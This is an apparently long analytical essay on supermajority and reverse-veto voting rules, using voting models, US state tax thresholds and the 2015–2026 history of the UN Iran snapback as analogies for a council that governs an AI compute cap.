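The economist Bruno Strulovici modelled a similar problem in *Learning While Voting* (2009). A group repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which has the same value for everyone, and a risky one, which is good for some members and bad for others. Members learn which group they belong to only by trying the risky option. The model shows that the group tries it too little, because the members who could swing the vote today know that others will also learn and change their votes, so they may lose control of later decisions. A state that voted to raise the cap might suffer while a majority prospered and kept the cap high, or it might prosper while the others suffered and restored the cap.

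Strulovici showed that the chance to learn can make experimenting less attractive to members of a group. It would never do so for a member who controlled every future decision, because that member could always stop a bad experiment and continue a good one. *Voting and Experimentation*, an earlier version of the paper, finds the same bias under any voting rule, with the group experimenting less than any member would if that member could dictate future decisions.

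Changing the reimposition threshold cannot remove this bias, because it only shifts the risk from one group of states to another. A high threshold prevents the states that lose from a relaxation from reversing it, and a low one lets them take away the other states' gains. In Strulovici's model, however, the risky option affects members differently. A severe AI accident could harm every state, and states that expect to share the danger have less reason to fear one another's votes. The model fits the economic gains from AI better, since those would probably go mostly to the few countries with leading developers.

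A laboratory study, *Collective experimentation*, tested a simplified version of this model with groups of participants. Some groups decided by majority throughout. Others used the rule that should do better in theory, which removes the vote at intermediate stages so the group cannot abandon a policy partway through. The groups with majority rule did better. The study did not compare different thresholds for going forward and going back, so it is only indirect evidence about unequal thresholds. But it gives some reason to doubt that real voters follow these strategies as closely as the models assume, and it does not support removing the power to reverse a decision midway.

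Some decisions cannot be reversed. In the formula, this means that no number of votes is enough to reimpose. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) studied a large, polarised electorate that votes repeatedly between remaining, which it can reconsider later, and leaving, which is final. The short-term effects of each choice vary from period to period. Even where society would be best off never leaving, a voting threshold at or slightly above a simple majority can lead to a quick exit. This is probably because voters who expect others to choose leaving soon have little to gain from voting to remain.

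They also found that setting the supermajority too low can be much worse than setting it too high, which supports a high lifting threshold for any part of a relaxation that could not be undone. By contrast, Dziuda and Loeper found that under certain symmetric conditions, total welfare falls as the required majority grows. The two results are compatible because voters in Dziuda and Loeper's model can always reverse a decision if enough of them agree. Which result is the better guide depends on how permanent the effects of lifting are.

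In an earlier working paper, *Brexit Dynamic Voting with an Irreversible Option*, Moldovanu and Rosar considered a rule that requires a majority or supermajority in two consecutive periods before the group can leave. This avoids a quick exit without requiring exactly the right threshold. An AI council could copy the rule by requiring ten votes to raise the cap and ten again a year later, before the increase took effect. A brief surge of enthusiasm or a temporary alliance would then not be enough. But the rule comes from a model of a large electorate, in which no single voter has much influence. In a council of fifteen, a powerful state could use the year between votes to pressure the others.

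### Taxes in states that make them harder to raise

Sixteen American states require a supermajority of legislators for some or all tax increases (Lee, 2019). The required share ranges from three fifths to three quarters, while tax cuts generally take a simple majority. Low taxes correspond to what would be the cap in an AI agreement, since giving them up takes more votes than restoring them.

California has required a two-thirds vote in both chambers to raise taxes since 1978. In its 40-seat Senate, raising a tax takes 27 votes and cutting one takes 21. By the formula above, the Senate changes nothing if between 20 and 26 senators want higher taxes, whether taxes are currently high or low.

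A simple comparison suggests that supermajority rules for raising taxes have almost no effect on tax levels. *Six reasons why supermajority requirements to raise taxes are a bad idea*, by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, compares taxes as a share of personal income since 1980. The average ranged from 9.7% to 10.8% in the seven states with strict supermajority rules, and from 9.7% to 10.9% in states without a broad constitutional requirement.

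But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of states would have had similar taxes without the rules. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, argued that they would not. In his model, a legislature controlled by a pro-tax party may adopt a supermajority rule to limit the party leadership's power over the agenda. States that favour taxes would then be more likely to have the rule, and without it their taxes would have been higher than elsewhere. The rule could therefore have reduced taxes even if the two groups have similar tax levels.

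Knight used two methods to get round this problem. First, he controlled for fixed differences between states, in effect comparing each state with itself before and after it adopted the rule. This accounts for attitudes that stay the same over time, but not for those that change around the time of adoption. He therefore also used measures of how hard it is to amend each state's constitution. These should affect whether a state adopts the rule without directly affecting its taxes, so they help separate the rule's effect from that of public opinion. He concluded that the requirements had significantly reduced taxes. Jordan and Hoffman's *The Revenue Impact of State Legislative Supermajority Voting Requirements* cites a second study, by Besley and Case, that also found lower taxes in states with the rule.

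Selection could also bias a simple comparison the other way, making the rule look more effective than it is. Jordan and Hoffman report that six states created the rule by citizens' initiative and the other ten adopted it by referendum. Voters who supported it presumably wanted lower taxes, and they may have elected legislators who would have kept taxes down anyway. An AI agreement would have the same problem, because the countries most willing to accept a high threshold for lifting a cap would be those that already wanted one. A cap that lasted for years would therefore not prove that the threshold had preserved it.

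*The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (Lee 2014) compares California with a synthetic control, a combination of other states weighted to resemble it before the supermajority rule took effect. The gap that opened between the two afterwards is the estimated effect of the rule. From 1979 to 2008, the rule reduced state taxes other than property tax by an average of $1.44 per $100 of personal income, or 21% of the total tax burden. The effect appeared immediately and then weakened.

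Some of this reduction may have had other causes. Proposition 13, which introduced the rule, also cut property taxes sharply, and California adopted a limit on state spending a year later. Comparing California with a synthetic version built from states without these changes cannot separate their effects on other taxes. Public anger about taxes, which led to all three changes, could also have restrained legislators for several years without any rule.

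Lee (2021), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, also found this weakening over time in data for 47 states from 1960 to 2008. After a state adopted the rule, its tax burden fell at first, but after about twelve years it slowly returned to its original level. This is the most worrying tax result for anyone hoping that a voting threshold could protect an AI cap for decades.

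Critics of supermajority tax rules often say that states avoid them by raising fees, which do not need a supermajority. Lee found no evidence for this. All fifty states have relied more on fees since 1960, including those without the rule.

Dziuda and Loeper's model offers another possible explanation. According to CBPP's *State Supermajority Rules to Raise Revenues*, states usually raise taxes substantially only after recessions, and they almost always offset these increases with cuts when the economy recovers. A legislature that knows it will need two thirds to raise taxes in the next recession has a reason to skip the cuts. Over several business cycles, the skipped cuts could offset the increases that the rule prevents. These studies do not measure tax cuts separately from tax increases, so they cannot test this explanation. They also provide little evidence about the reimposition threshold,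 because cutting taxes takes a simple majority with or without the rule.

The effect may also depend on who pays the tax. *Majority Rule versus Supermajority Rules*, which covers all fifty states from 1970 to 2008, finds that taxes on narrow groups were lower where the required majority was larger, but taxes that most people pay were not.

This fits an argument by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock that supermajorities stop a majority from exploiting a minority but do not prevent changes that benefit nearly everyone. If this held for an AI council, a ten-vote threshold would work best against a relaxation that helped a few countries with large AI companies at the others' expense. It would do less to stop a relaxation that most governments wanted, even if they were wrong about the danger.

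### Exemptions and court rulings

Although Lee found no general shift to fees, Arkansas shows how exempting some taxes from a supermajority rule can shift increases to them. The state's 1934 rule requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers to raise the income tax and some other taxes. Jordan and Hoffman explain that it applies only to taxes that existed at the time. The permanent sales tax, introduced in 1941, is therefore exempt, and the legislature has since relied heavily on it. Sales and use taxes have risen six times, according to an article in Tax Notes, whereas the income tax rose in 1971 for the first time since 1929. The rule made the protected taxes harder to raise, but the state still found new revenue. An AI agreement with a strict limit on training compute and an easier procedure for other ways of improving models could have the same problem.

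Courts have also weakened some of these thresholds. Lee cites *Guinn v. Legislature of Nevada*, a 2003 case that arose when Nevada's legislature could not reach two thirds for a tax increase to fund its schools. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the duty to pay for education took priority and that a simple majority would be enough, but it abandoned that reasoning three years later. Lee also cites a 2013 case in which Washington's Supreme Court struck down the state's two-thirds rule because it was only in ordinary law, and the constitution let a majority pass bills. An AI council that adopted a ten-vote threshold in its own rules of procedure could face a similar challenge if the treaty required only a majority.

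## How the Iran snapback was designed

The UN Security Council's 2015 rule for Iran was far more lopsided than any American state's tax threshold. Lifting the UN's nuclear sanctions took nine of the Council's fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. Any one of those five could then reimpose the sanctions.

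### Why an ordinary vote would not do

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, with Russia and China voting for all of them. The resolutions mainly demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Four of the six imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, these first covered nuclear and missile goods and by 2010 included travel bans and a full arms embargo.

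The JCPOA offered Iran an end to these sanctions in return for limits on its nuclear work. But Western negotiators could not assume that Russia and China would vote for sanctions again. If Iran cheated and the other fourteen Security Council members agreed to act, a Russian veto would let Iran keep both the sanctions relief and the forbidden programme. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explained to Just Security that the snapback let participants restore sanctions without the risk of a veto.

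The negotiators first considered other designs, which Laurent Fabius, then France's foreign minister, described in IRIS's *La genèse de l’accord du 14 juillet 2015 sur le nucléaire iranien* (2016). In autumn 2014 the American team proposed a "stand-alone" text. The Council would appear to repeal the old resolutions, but their provisions would move to a separate document that a new resolution made binding on all states. The French doubted that this was legally sound. They and the Russians preferred a "roadmap", a single resolution that would lift sanctions in stages as Iran carried out its commitments. By January 2015 Iran wanted neither and insisted that all UN sanctions end immediately, reportedly because President Rouhani thought he could not otherwise defend a deal against conservatives at home.

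In March the Americans returned to the stand-alone text and added a snapback. Fabius told his American counterpart, John Kerry, that he still preferred the roadmap, and he doubted that Russia would accept such a departure from Council practice. Russia accepted it, and the final resolution followed the American design closely. It ended the old resolutions but kept temporary limits on arms and missile transfers by requiring all states to comply with parts of an attached statement by the six powers. The roadmap would have guarded against cheating by lifting sanctions slowly. With the snapback, the Council could lift most of them in one step because they would be easy to restore.

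Accounts differ on who wanted the clause. In October 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called it a "legal trap" and largely the creation of Mohammad Javad Zarif, who had negotiated for Iran. Zarif replied that it had replaced a worse Russian and French idea, under which the Council would have suspended sanctions for six months at a time, according to *Zarif and Lavrov*, an article by the Iranian American advocacy group NIAC. Fabius's account, published nine years earlier, supports part of Zarif's version, since it says that the Americans promoted the snapback and that France and Russia favoured a staged alternative. Six-month suspensions would have been harsher on Iran because, if each renewal needed a Council resolution, a permanent member would have had two chances a year to end the relief without alleging any violation.

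### From a complaint to the return of sanctions

The snapback procedure is in paragraphs 10 to 13 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* and in paragraphs 36 and 37 of the JCPOA, which is annexed to the resolution. A complaint starts in the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants.

| Stage | Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | 15 days, or longer if all agree | The participants try to settle the complaint |
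| Foreign ministers, an Advisory Board, or both at once | 15 days, or longer for the ministers if all agree | The three-member board gives a non-binding opinion |
| Joint Commission again | Up to 5 days | The participants consider the board's opinion |
| Notice to the Security Council | Starts a 30-day clock | The complaining state reports "significant non-performance" |
| Draft resolution to continue the relief | 10 days for any Council member to submit one | If nobody does, the Council's president must |
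| Vote | Within the 30 days | The Council adopts or rejects the draft |
| Sanctions return | Midnight GMT after the thirtieth day | Automatic, unless the Council has adopted the draft or the complaining state has reported the issue resolved |

Paragraph 10 lists eight participants: the five permanent members, Germany, the EU and Iran. Paragraph 11 lets only a participant *state* trigger the snapback, which excludes the EU. In *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), the law professor Jean Galbraith suggested that the EU hardly needed this power, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom each had it. She also considered legal worries about treating the EU like a state. Iran could trigger the snapback in theory, but it would only be restoring sanctions on itself. If other participants broke the deal, Iran's practical remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments.

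The state that gives notice needs only to believe that another participant has significantly failed to meet its commitments. No court or inspector has to confirm it, and neither text defines "significant". The Council said only that it intended to consider the Advisory Board's opinion and the views of the states involved.

It is also unclear whether a state has to complete the dispute procedure before going to the Council. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use it, and paragraph 11 requires only a notice. But under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, the notice is expected to describe the state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. A state needs at least 65 days to restore sanctions if the procedure is compulsory, by Galbraith's count, and 30 if it is not. Sedehi explains in *UN Sanctions on Iran* that Iran, Russia and China relied on this point in 2025. Other participants could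 not use the procedure to stall indefinitely, because any extension also needs the complaining state's agreement.

Once the 30-day period started, opponents of sanctions could not prevent their return by refusing to act. If no member submitted a draft resolution, the president had to, and if the president refused to hold the vote, the sanctions would return anyway. Only the complaining state could stop the process without a vote, so Iran had 30 days in which it could keep its sanctions relief by satisfying that government alone.

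### Who could trigger and who could veto

Continuing the relief takes nine votes in favour and no veto. One permanent member can defeat the draft by voting against it, and any seven members can defeat it by voting against or abstaining. The table compares this with an ordinary resolution to restore sanctions, which would also need nine votes and no veto.

| What Council members want | Ordinary vote to restore sanctions | Vote to continue relief under Resolution 2231 |
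|---|---|---|
| Fourteen want sanctions, Russia wants relief | Russia vetoes; relief continues | One vote in favour; sanctions return |
| The United States wants sanctions, fourteen want relief | One vote in favour; relief continues | The United States vetoes; sanctions return |
| Eight want relief, seven abstain | No votes in favour; relief continues | Eight votes in favour; sanctions return |
| All five permanent members and four others want relief, six others want sanctions | Six votes in favour; relief continues | Nine votes in favour and no veto; relief continues |

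The third row shows that sanctions can return without a veto, which gives the ten elected members some influence, as Sievers and Daws (2020) pointed out in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*. Many summaries mention only the veto. The Arms Control Association, for instance, describes a permanent member introducing a draft to continue the relief and then vetoing it.

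The power to trigger snapback is separate from the power to veto. Germany can trigger it but has no veto, because it is a participant without a permanent seat. If Germany gave notice alone and all five permanent members supported continued relief, sanctions would return only if seven of the other ten members withheld their votes. France could give notice and then veto the draft to continue relief, restoring the sanctions even if every other member opposed that. A permanent member that was no longer a participant could still veto but would need another state to give notice, which is why it mattered so much in 2020 whether the United States still counted as a participant after leaving the deal.

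The term "reverse veto" can be confusing because legal scholars first used it for almost the opposite problem. In 1993 David Caron applied it to each permanent member's power to stop the Council from ending a resolution. Galbraith (2015) uses Caron's sense in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* when she calls the snapback a way around the reverse veto. The snapback is itself a reverse veto in the sense used above for AI limits.

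### What would return, and for how long

A successful trigger restores all the provisions of the six earlier resolutions, however narrow the complaint. A government that wanted to punish a modest breach with modest sanctions could not do so through the trigger alone. The Council could "decide otherwise" and restore only some of the provisions, but that would take an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

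The restored sanctions would also have no end date. Resolution 2231 was due to expire after ten years and end the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue, but paragraphs 9 and 12 cancel that expiry if the sanctions come back. Lifting them again would take nine votes and no veto, so one permanent member could restore the sanctions and then keep them in force indefinitely.

The snapback did much less to restore enforcement. The UN Security Council ended seven resolutions in 2016 but provided for the return of only six. The seventh, *Resolution 2224 (2015)*, had extended the mandate of the experts who investigated breaches of the sanctions, but only until July 2016. Sievers and Daws thought that the Council's sanctions committee would presumably return and that a new expert panel would probably follow. But renewing the panel's mandate takes a Council resolution, which Russia could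 veto even though it could not veto the return of the sanctions. Any committee member, including Russia, could also stop the committee from adding a company to the sanctions list, because the committee has the same fifteen members as the Council and, as Sedehi notes, decides by consensus.

### Protections for companies and for Iran

The possibility of sanctions returning within a month could have deterred companies from doing business with Iran, leaving it with little benefit from sanctions relief. Paragraph 14 therefore exempts contracts signed before the sanctions return, and paragraph 15 rules out penalties for earlier business that the rules allowed at the time. The cut-off is the date the sanctions return, so a company could still sign a protected contract during the 30 days after the notice.

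The exemption covers a contract only if the work under it is consistent with the JCPOA, with Resolution 2231 and also with the earlier resolutions. Read literally, this condition excludes any contract for something the old sanctions prohibited, although those are the contracts that most need protection.

Iran protected itself by stating that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part", and the Council took note of this in paragraph 13. A government considering the trigger therefore had to weigh the sanctions it would regain against the nuclear limits and inspections it might lose. This would discourage it from acting over a small breach, but it would have much less to lose if Iran had already abandoned most of its commitments.

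The trigger was also temporary. Resolution 2231 was to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after Adoption Day, the date the JCPOA took effect, which fell 90 days after the Council's vote on 20 July 2015. Because of the 30-day clock, a state had to give notice by about mid-September 2025, or start by about mid-August if it first had to complete the 35-day dispute procedure. Finke objects to fixed end dates for AI agreements because everyone knows when to apply pressure, and the same objection applies here. A government that was content to keep the trigger in reserve in 2020 would have to use it in 2025, before it expired.

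Exemptions for individual exports also used a reversed vote, but one that favoured permission. States that wanted to supply Iran with certain nuclear goods submitted proposals, which the Joint Commission reviewed. Under paragraph 16, the Commission's recommendations took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting them within five working days. A permanent member that supported a recommended sale could veto the rejection. The same Council decision therefore made permission the default for individual exports, even though it made restriction the default for the sanctions as a whole.

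### What each government thought it had gained

The Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, but its members described the snapback differently in the speeches that followed. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) summarises those speeches. The American ambassador, Samantha Power, presented the snapback as a way to reinstate sanctions if Iran did not comply. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, spoke of "reliable filters" for resolving disagreements, which suggests that he expected the dispute procedure to settle most complaints before they reached a vote. The British representative said that the Council had needed a "novel working method" to keep its oversight.

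The American government also had to persuade a sceptical Congress. President Obama told the public in August 2015 that "America can trigger snapback on our own". Gérard Araud, France's ambassador in Washington, similarly argued in the Atlantic Council's *Snapback* that the procedure put the burden of finding a majority on opponents of sanctions. He called it an "unprecedented flexibility" from the permanent members.

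Iran secured a one-step end to the old resolutions, without the staged reviews that France and Russia had wanted. Its delegate told the Council that the sanctions had been unjustified from the start and welcomed their termination. Opinion in Tehran was more mixed. A parliamentary commission found both strong points and "significant weaknesses" in the results of the negotiations, according to Critical Threats' *JCPOA Committee Report Translation* (2016).

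It is harder to explain why Russia and China agreed. NIAC's *Iran and the UN “Snapback” Deadline* calls the snapback a significant concession by the two countries, since it let Western powers get round their vetoes. In 2025 Lavrov said that Russia had no reason to object to a formula that Iran had accepted. Russia and China also had an interest in limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States could have vetoed any relief without such a safeguard.

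### What legal scholars said in 2015

Galbraith called the clause a "trigger termination", a provision that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. She described such clauses by who can activate them, what standard they must apply and how long the termination takes. Resolution 2231 lets any of seven states activate the clause if it believes there has been significant non-performance, and the termination takes 30 days. The Council had occasionally given a similar power to the Secretary-General, but this seemed to be the first time it had given it to individual states.

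Galbraith thought the main benefit comes before anyone uses the trigger. A permanent member that is unsure about a resolution is more willing to vote for it if it knows it can get out later. Similarly, in the earlier example, a state votes to lift a cap only because the council could quickly restore it. The threat of using the trigger also gives the states that hold it more say in how others carry out the resolution. Galbraith expected states to use it fairly rarely, because a state that acted alone could face serious political consequences.

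Galbraith concluded that the snapback clause was lawful, but "with little room to spare". The UN Charter has no rules on how resolutions end, and the Council often lets states decide how to carry out its decisions, including decisions to use force. She argued that letting a state end a resolution is usually less dangerous than this, because the state can do only one thing with that power. Her argument is less reassuring for Resolution 2231 because, as she acknowledged, ending a provision of that resolution puts sanctions back on a country.

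In her view, the protection against abuse was that the state giving notice must believe in good faith that a serious violation has occurred. If it plainly did not, other governments could treat the notice as invalid and decline to apply the sanctions. But neither text names anyone to judge good faith, so a government that opposed the sanctions could reject the notice as invalid and not apply them, even though it could not veto them.

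Galbraith thought the Council should use such clauses more often, though usually with a higher threshold than one state, such as two permanent members acting together or a majority of the Council. She also suggested trading one safeguard for another. A trigger with wide discretion for the Secretary-General and a one-week delay might be about as easy to use as one with a two-permanent-member threshold, a specific standard and a two-month wait, while seeming more legitimate. Caron's original proposal was more egalitarian than the Iran clause. It would have strengthened the elected members by letting a supermajority of the Council end a resolution over a permanent member's objection.

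John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, feared the precedent. He warned in August 2015 that others could use the same device to defeat the veto of any permanent member, especially the United States. The next day Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, answered that any similar clause would almost certainly come in a substantive resolution, which each permanent member could veto at the outset. Nor could the Council weaken the veto through a procedural vote, because that would mean amending the Charter, which requires ratification by all five. (The Council also declared in paragraph 27 that the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent for other states, though this cannot stop anyone from copying them.)

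Sievers and Daws were right that no permanent member could lose its veto in this way without first agreeing to it. But a government may later regret agreeing, and Resolution 2231 had no procedure for withdrawing consent. Russia opposed the return of sanctions in 2025 but could not block it with its veto.

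## What happened when the Iran snapback was used, 2020 to 2026

Governments have given notice under the Iran snapback twice. The United States did so in August 2020, after leaving the nuclear deal, and almost every other member of the Security Council denied that it still had the right to do so. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in August 2025, and UN sanctions returned thirty days later despite Russian and Chinese opposition. Since then Russia and China have kept the Council from monitoring the sanctions, and there is little evidence that the sanctions have changed what Iran or its main partners do since returning.

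### The American attempt in 2020

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would stop carrying out the JCPOA and reimpose its own sanctions on Iran. In August 2020 his administration notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of the deal. Only a "JCPOA participant State" could give that notice, so the dispute was about whether the United States still counted as one, having withdrawn two years earlier.

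Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the UN, made the American case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (Craft, 2020). She began with the wording of Resolution 2231. Paragraph 10 names the United States among the "JCPOA participants", and Craft read this as a defined term whose meaning the Council had fixed in 2015. She argued that the Council could have limited the trigger to states "currently" taking part but did not. It did add the word "State", which excluded the EU, so in her view the drafters had evidently considered who should hold the trigger and chosen only that restriction.

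Craft then argued that a president's announcement could not alter the list, because only the Council can change its own resolutions. She compared the list to a 2020 resolution on Mali that defined "the Malian parties" as the government and certain armed groups, and argued that no country could declare that one of those groups was no longer included.

Her last argument was that the United States had broken no legal obligation by leaving the JCPOA, because it was a political arrangement that the Council had endorsed without making it binding. So even if a state could lose the right to trigger snapback by violating its obligations, the United States had not lost it.

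Opponents replied that "participant" meant a state actually taking part in the deal, regardless of which states paragraph 10 named. France, Germany and the United Kingdom said that the United States had ceased to be a participant when it withdrew. Some governments also argued that a country could not ignore its obligations under a deal and still use its rights under it. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected. Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, said there was no consensus and took no further action.

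Craft's reading of the text was reasonable, but it would have let a state that had abandoned the deal end it for everyone who remained. The other members could not stop this by a vote, because the United States would have vetoed any draft to continue the sanctions relief, so they disputed the notice instead.

Under the rules, inaction should have favoured the United States, which declared in September 2020 that the sanctions were back. But nearly every other government thought the declaration had no legal effect and carried on as before. The UN Secretariat did not restore the sanctions list, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. Global Sanctions' *UN Security Council debates UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) accordingly describes the 2025 reimposition as the first since 2015.

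### The European notice and the offer of a delay

The three European states' power to trigger the snapback was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. Iran had started cutting back its compliance with the nuclear deal about a year after the American withdrawal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war. Iran then restricted its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

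According to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025), the E3 offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran restored inspectors' access, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and held talks with the United States. The E3 said Iran had not taken up the offer, and on 28 August they gave notice.

Their letter cited a uranium stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms, over forty times the JCPOA limit. The stockpile included several hundred kilograms at 60% purity, not far below the 90% typical of weapons, and inspectors could not account for that material after the June bombing. The letter also listed advanced centrifuges and reduced monitoring, according to *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council.

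On 9 September, during the thirty days that followed, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including at the bombed sites. But the agreement set no deadlines for Iran, nobody could have verified Iran's compliance before the thirty days ended, and the E3 were not satisfied.

The two sides still disagreed about the facts when the Council met on 26 September. France's ambassador said that inspectors had not reached the most sensitive sites. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, replied that they were in the country inspecting facilities right then, according to UNifeed's *UN / IRAN SANCTIONS VOTE* (2025). Both statements could be true, since inspectors could visit undamaged plants without seeing the bombed ones. Russia maintained that Iran had made serious progress on all three conditions. The procedure assigned no one to settle the dispute, so the E3 judged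 for themselves whether Iran had met the terms they had set.

The Cairo agreement came twelve days after the notice, which suggests that the threat of sanctions had some influence, though Iran was also negotiating under the threat of further attacks. The E3 had the most influence during the thirty days after the notice, because once the sanctions returned, the E3 could no longer offer to postpone them.

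### Two votes on relief

South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, submitted the required draft on 8 September, after no other member had done so within ten days. The draft would have kept the old sanctions terminated. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, while Guyana and South Korea abstained. The other nine members voted against it: the three Western permanent members, three more European states (Slovenia, Greece and Denmark), two African ones (Somalia and Sierra Leone) and Panama.

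A week later the Council voted on a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 until 18 April 2026. All fifteen members voted as before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining.

Several of the nine opponents said they wanted more time in exchange for specific steps by Iran, but neither draft offered this. The first would have permanently ended the six old resolutions, as the British representative pointed out in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The second required nothing from Iran in return for the delay. Sierra Leone objected that it lacked "concrete and timebound steps", and Slovenia wanted any extension to carry precise conditions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A compromise would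 have needed nine votes and no veto, so Russia, China and the three Western permanent members would all have had to accept it. They could not agree, and all the sanctions returned.

The South Korean draft to continue sanctions relief failed because it received four votes and needed nine. Support from both abstainers would still have left it three votes short. If it had reached nine, the negative votes of France, the United Kingdom and the United States would have counted as vetoes and blocked it.

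An ordinary resolution imposing the same sanctions would have failed. It also needs nine votes, and it would have had exactly nine if every state that voted against relief had voted for sanctions, but Russia or China could then have vetoed it. The reversed vote removed that veto and made the result depend much less on individual members. If Panama or Somalia had abstained, an ordinary resolution would have had only eight votes and failed even without a veto, but the snapback would still have reimposed the sanctions.

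The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on Saturday 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so some accounts date it to 28 September. They froze assets, barred conventional arms deals and some travel, and restricted Iran's missile and nuclear work (Amiri, 2025, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). This time the UN Secretariat treated the trigger as valid and restored the old sanctions list and the sanctions committee's website.

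### The dispute over whether the trigger was valid

Russia, China and Iran say that none of this had legal effect. They rejected the E3's notice in a joint letter on 2 September 2025, before either vote. Russia voted on 19 September, but said it did so only to support the sanctions relief and did not recognise the procedure. After the second vote, its representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback."

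One of their arguments is that the E3 skipped the dispute procedure. Sedehi explains that the E3 began that procedure in 2020, but the Joint Commission never met and the later stages never took place. Britain answers that paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. Sedehi points out that this is inconsistent, because when Iran cited the American withdrawal to justify its own cutbacks, the E3 objected that Iran had not completed the same procedure.

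The three governments also argue that the E3 had broken the deal by aligning themselves with the United States after its withdrawal, keeping some national sanctions and failing to deliver the trade that Iran was supposed to gain. Their joint letter quotes the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, under which a party that disowns its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. The Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on this principle, known as "clean hands", at the preliminary stage, though it has left open whether the argument could succeed later. Sedehi thinks the three governments would do better to rely on the broader principles of reciprocity and good faith.

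Iran's complaint about good faith relates to the last weeks before the sanctions returned. Araghchi said that the Cairo agreement had addressed the E3's concerns about inspections. He also said that he had reached an understanding with the French foreign minister two days before the second vote, but that American pressure had then ended it. France, however, said that Iran had refused to make specific commitments on access, its uranium or talks with Washington.

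The claim that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 depends on whether the snapback notice was valid. If it was valid, the sanctions came back three weeks before that date and cancelled the planned expiry. The E3 and the United States accept only that the parts of the resolution granting relief have lapsed. If the notice was invalid, the resolution's ten-year term ended as planned, and so did the Council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue.

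The E3 have the stronger case on the text of paragraph 11. They also meet the test Galbraith proposed in 2015, a good-faith belief that a serious violation has occurred, since Iran's stockpile was far above the agreed limit. The most serious argument against them is that the JCPOA expects a state to try the dispute procedure first. But no court has automatic jurisdiction to settle the question, and the Council could settle it only with a resolution that one side or the other would veto.

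The American attempt in 2020 and the European one in 2025 relied on nearly the same text but ended differently, largely because other governments reacted differently. In 2020 thirteen members rejected the notice. In 2025 nine voted against continuing the relief, and the Secretariat acted on the result. Russia has protested that the Secretariat should not have taken sides, citing the Charter's rule on its independence. Although the text lets one participant trigger the snapback alone, in practice enough other governments, and the officials who keep the sanctions list, also had to accept the notice. Two cases cannot show how much acceptance is enough, but they suggest that a trigger used against nearly everyone else's wishes will have little effect.

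### A sanctions committee without a chair

The restored resolutions brought back the 1737 committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it. The committee is supposed to keep the sanctions list, consider exemptions, examine violations and report to the Council every ninety days. Because it works by consensus, any Council member can stop a proposed decision by objecting within ten days. All members must also agree on the agenda of each meeting, so Russia and China can each block all of the committee's work without using a veto.

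They have done so throughout 2026. In March they objected to a draft report the United States had written for the committee. In April they opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list and rejected the experts the Secretariat had proposed to investigate violations, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

The dispute also spread to committees unrelated to Iran. Each year the Council agrees on chairs for all its committees and working groups as a single package. Russia and China would not accept a package that included the 1737 committee, while the Western members insisted on including it, so none of these bodies had a chair. By July this was the longest gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

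The Council's monthly presidents took over the most urgent tasks, but the committees on Libya, Haiti, South Sudan and other countries did only the minimum. For example, they could not hear from UN agencies, or from their own experts between reports. This was partly because a president has plenty of other work. Some members also thought that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to settle the dispute.

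Colombia tried to separate the Iran (1737) committee from the others. Under its plan, members would informally agree on a chair for the committee, which would then meet and appoint that person. The Council could then publish a list of the other chairs that did not mention the Iran committee. Most members accepted this, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had previously refused to treat the committee separately. Russia and China were uncomfortable because the committee would still have to meet, which would have implied that it existed. In August the deadlock was in its eighth month, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

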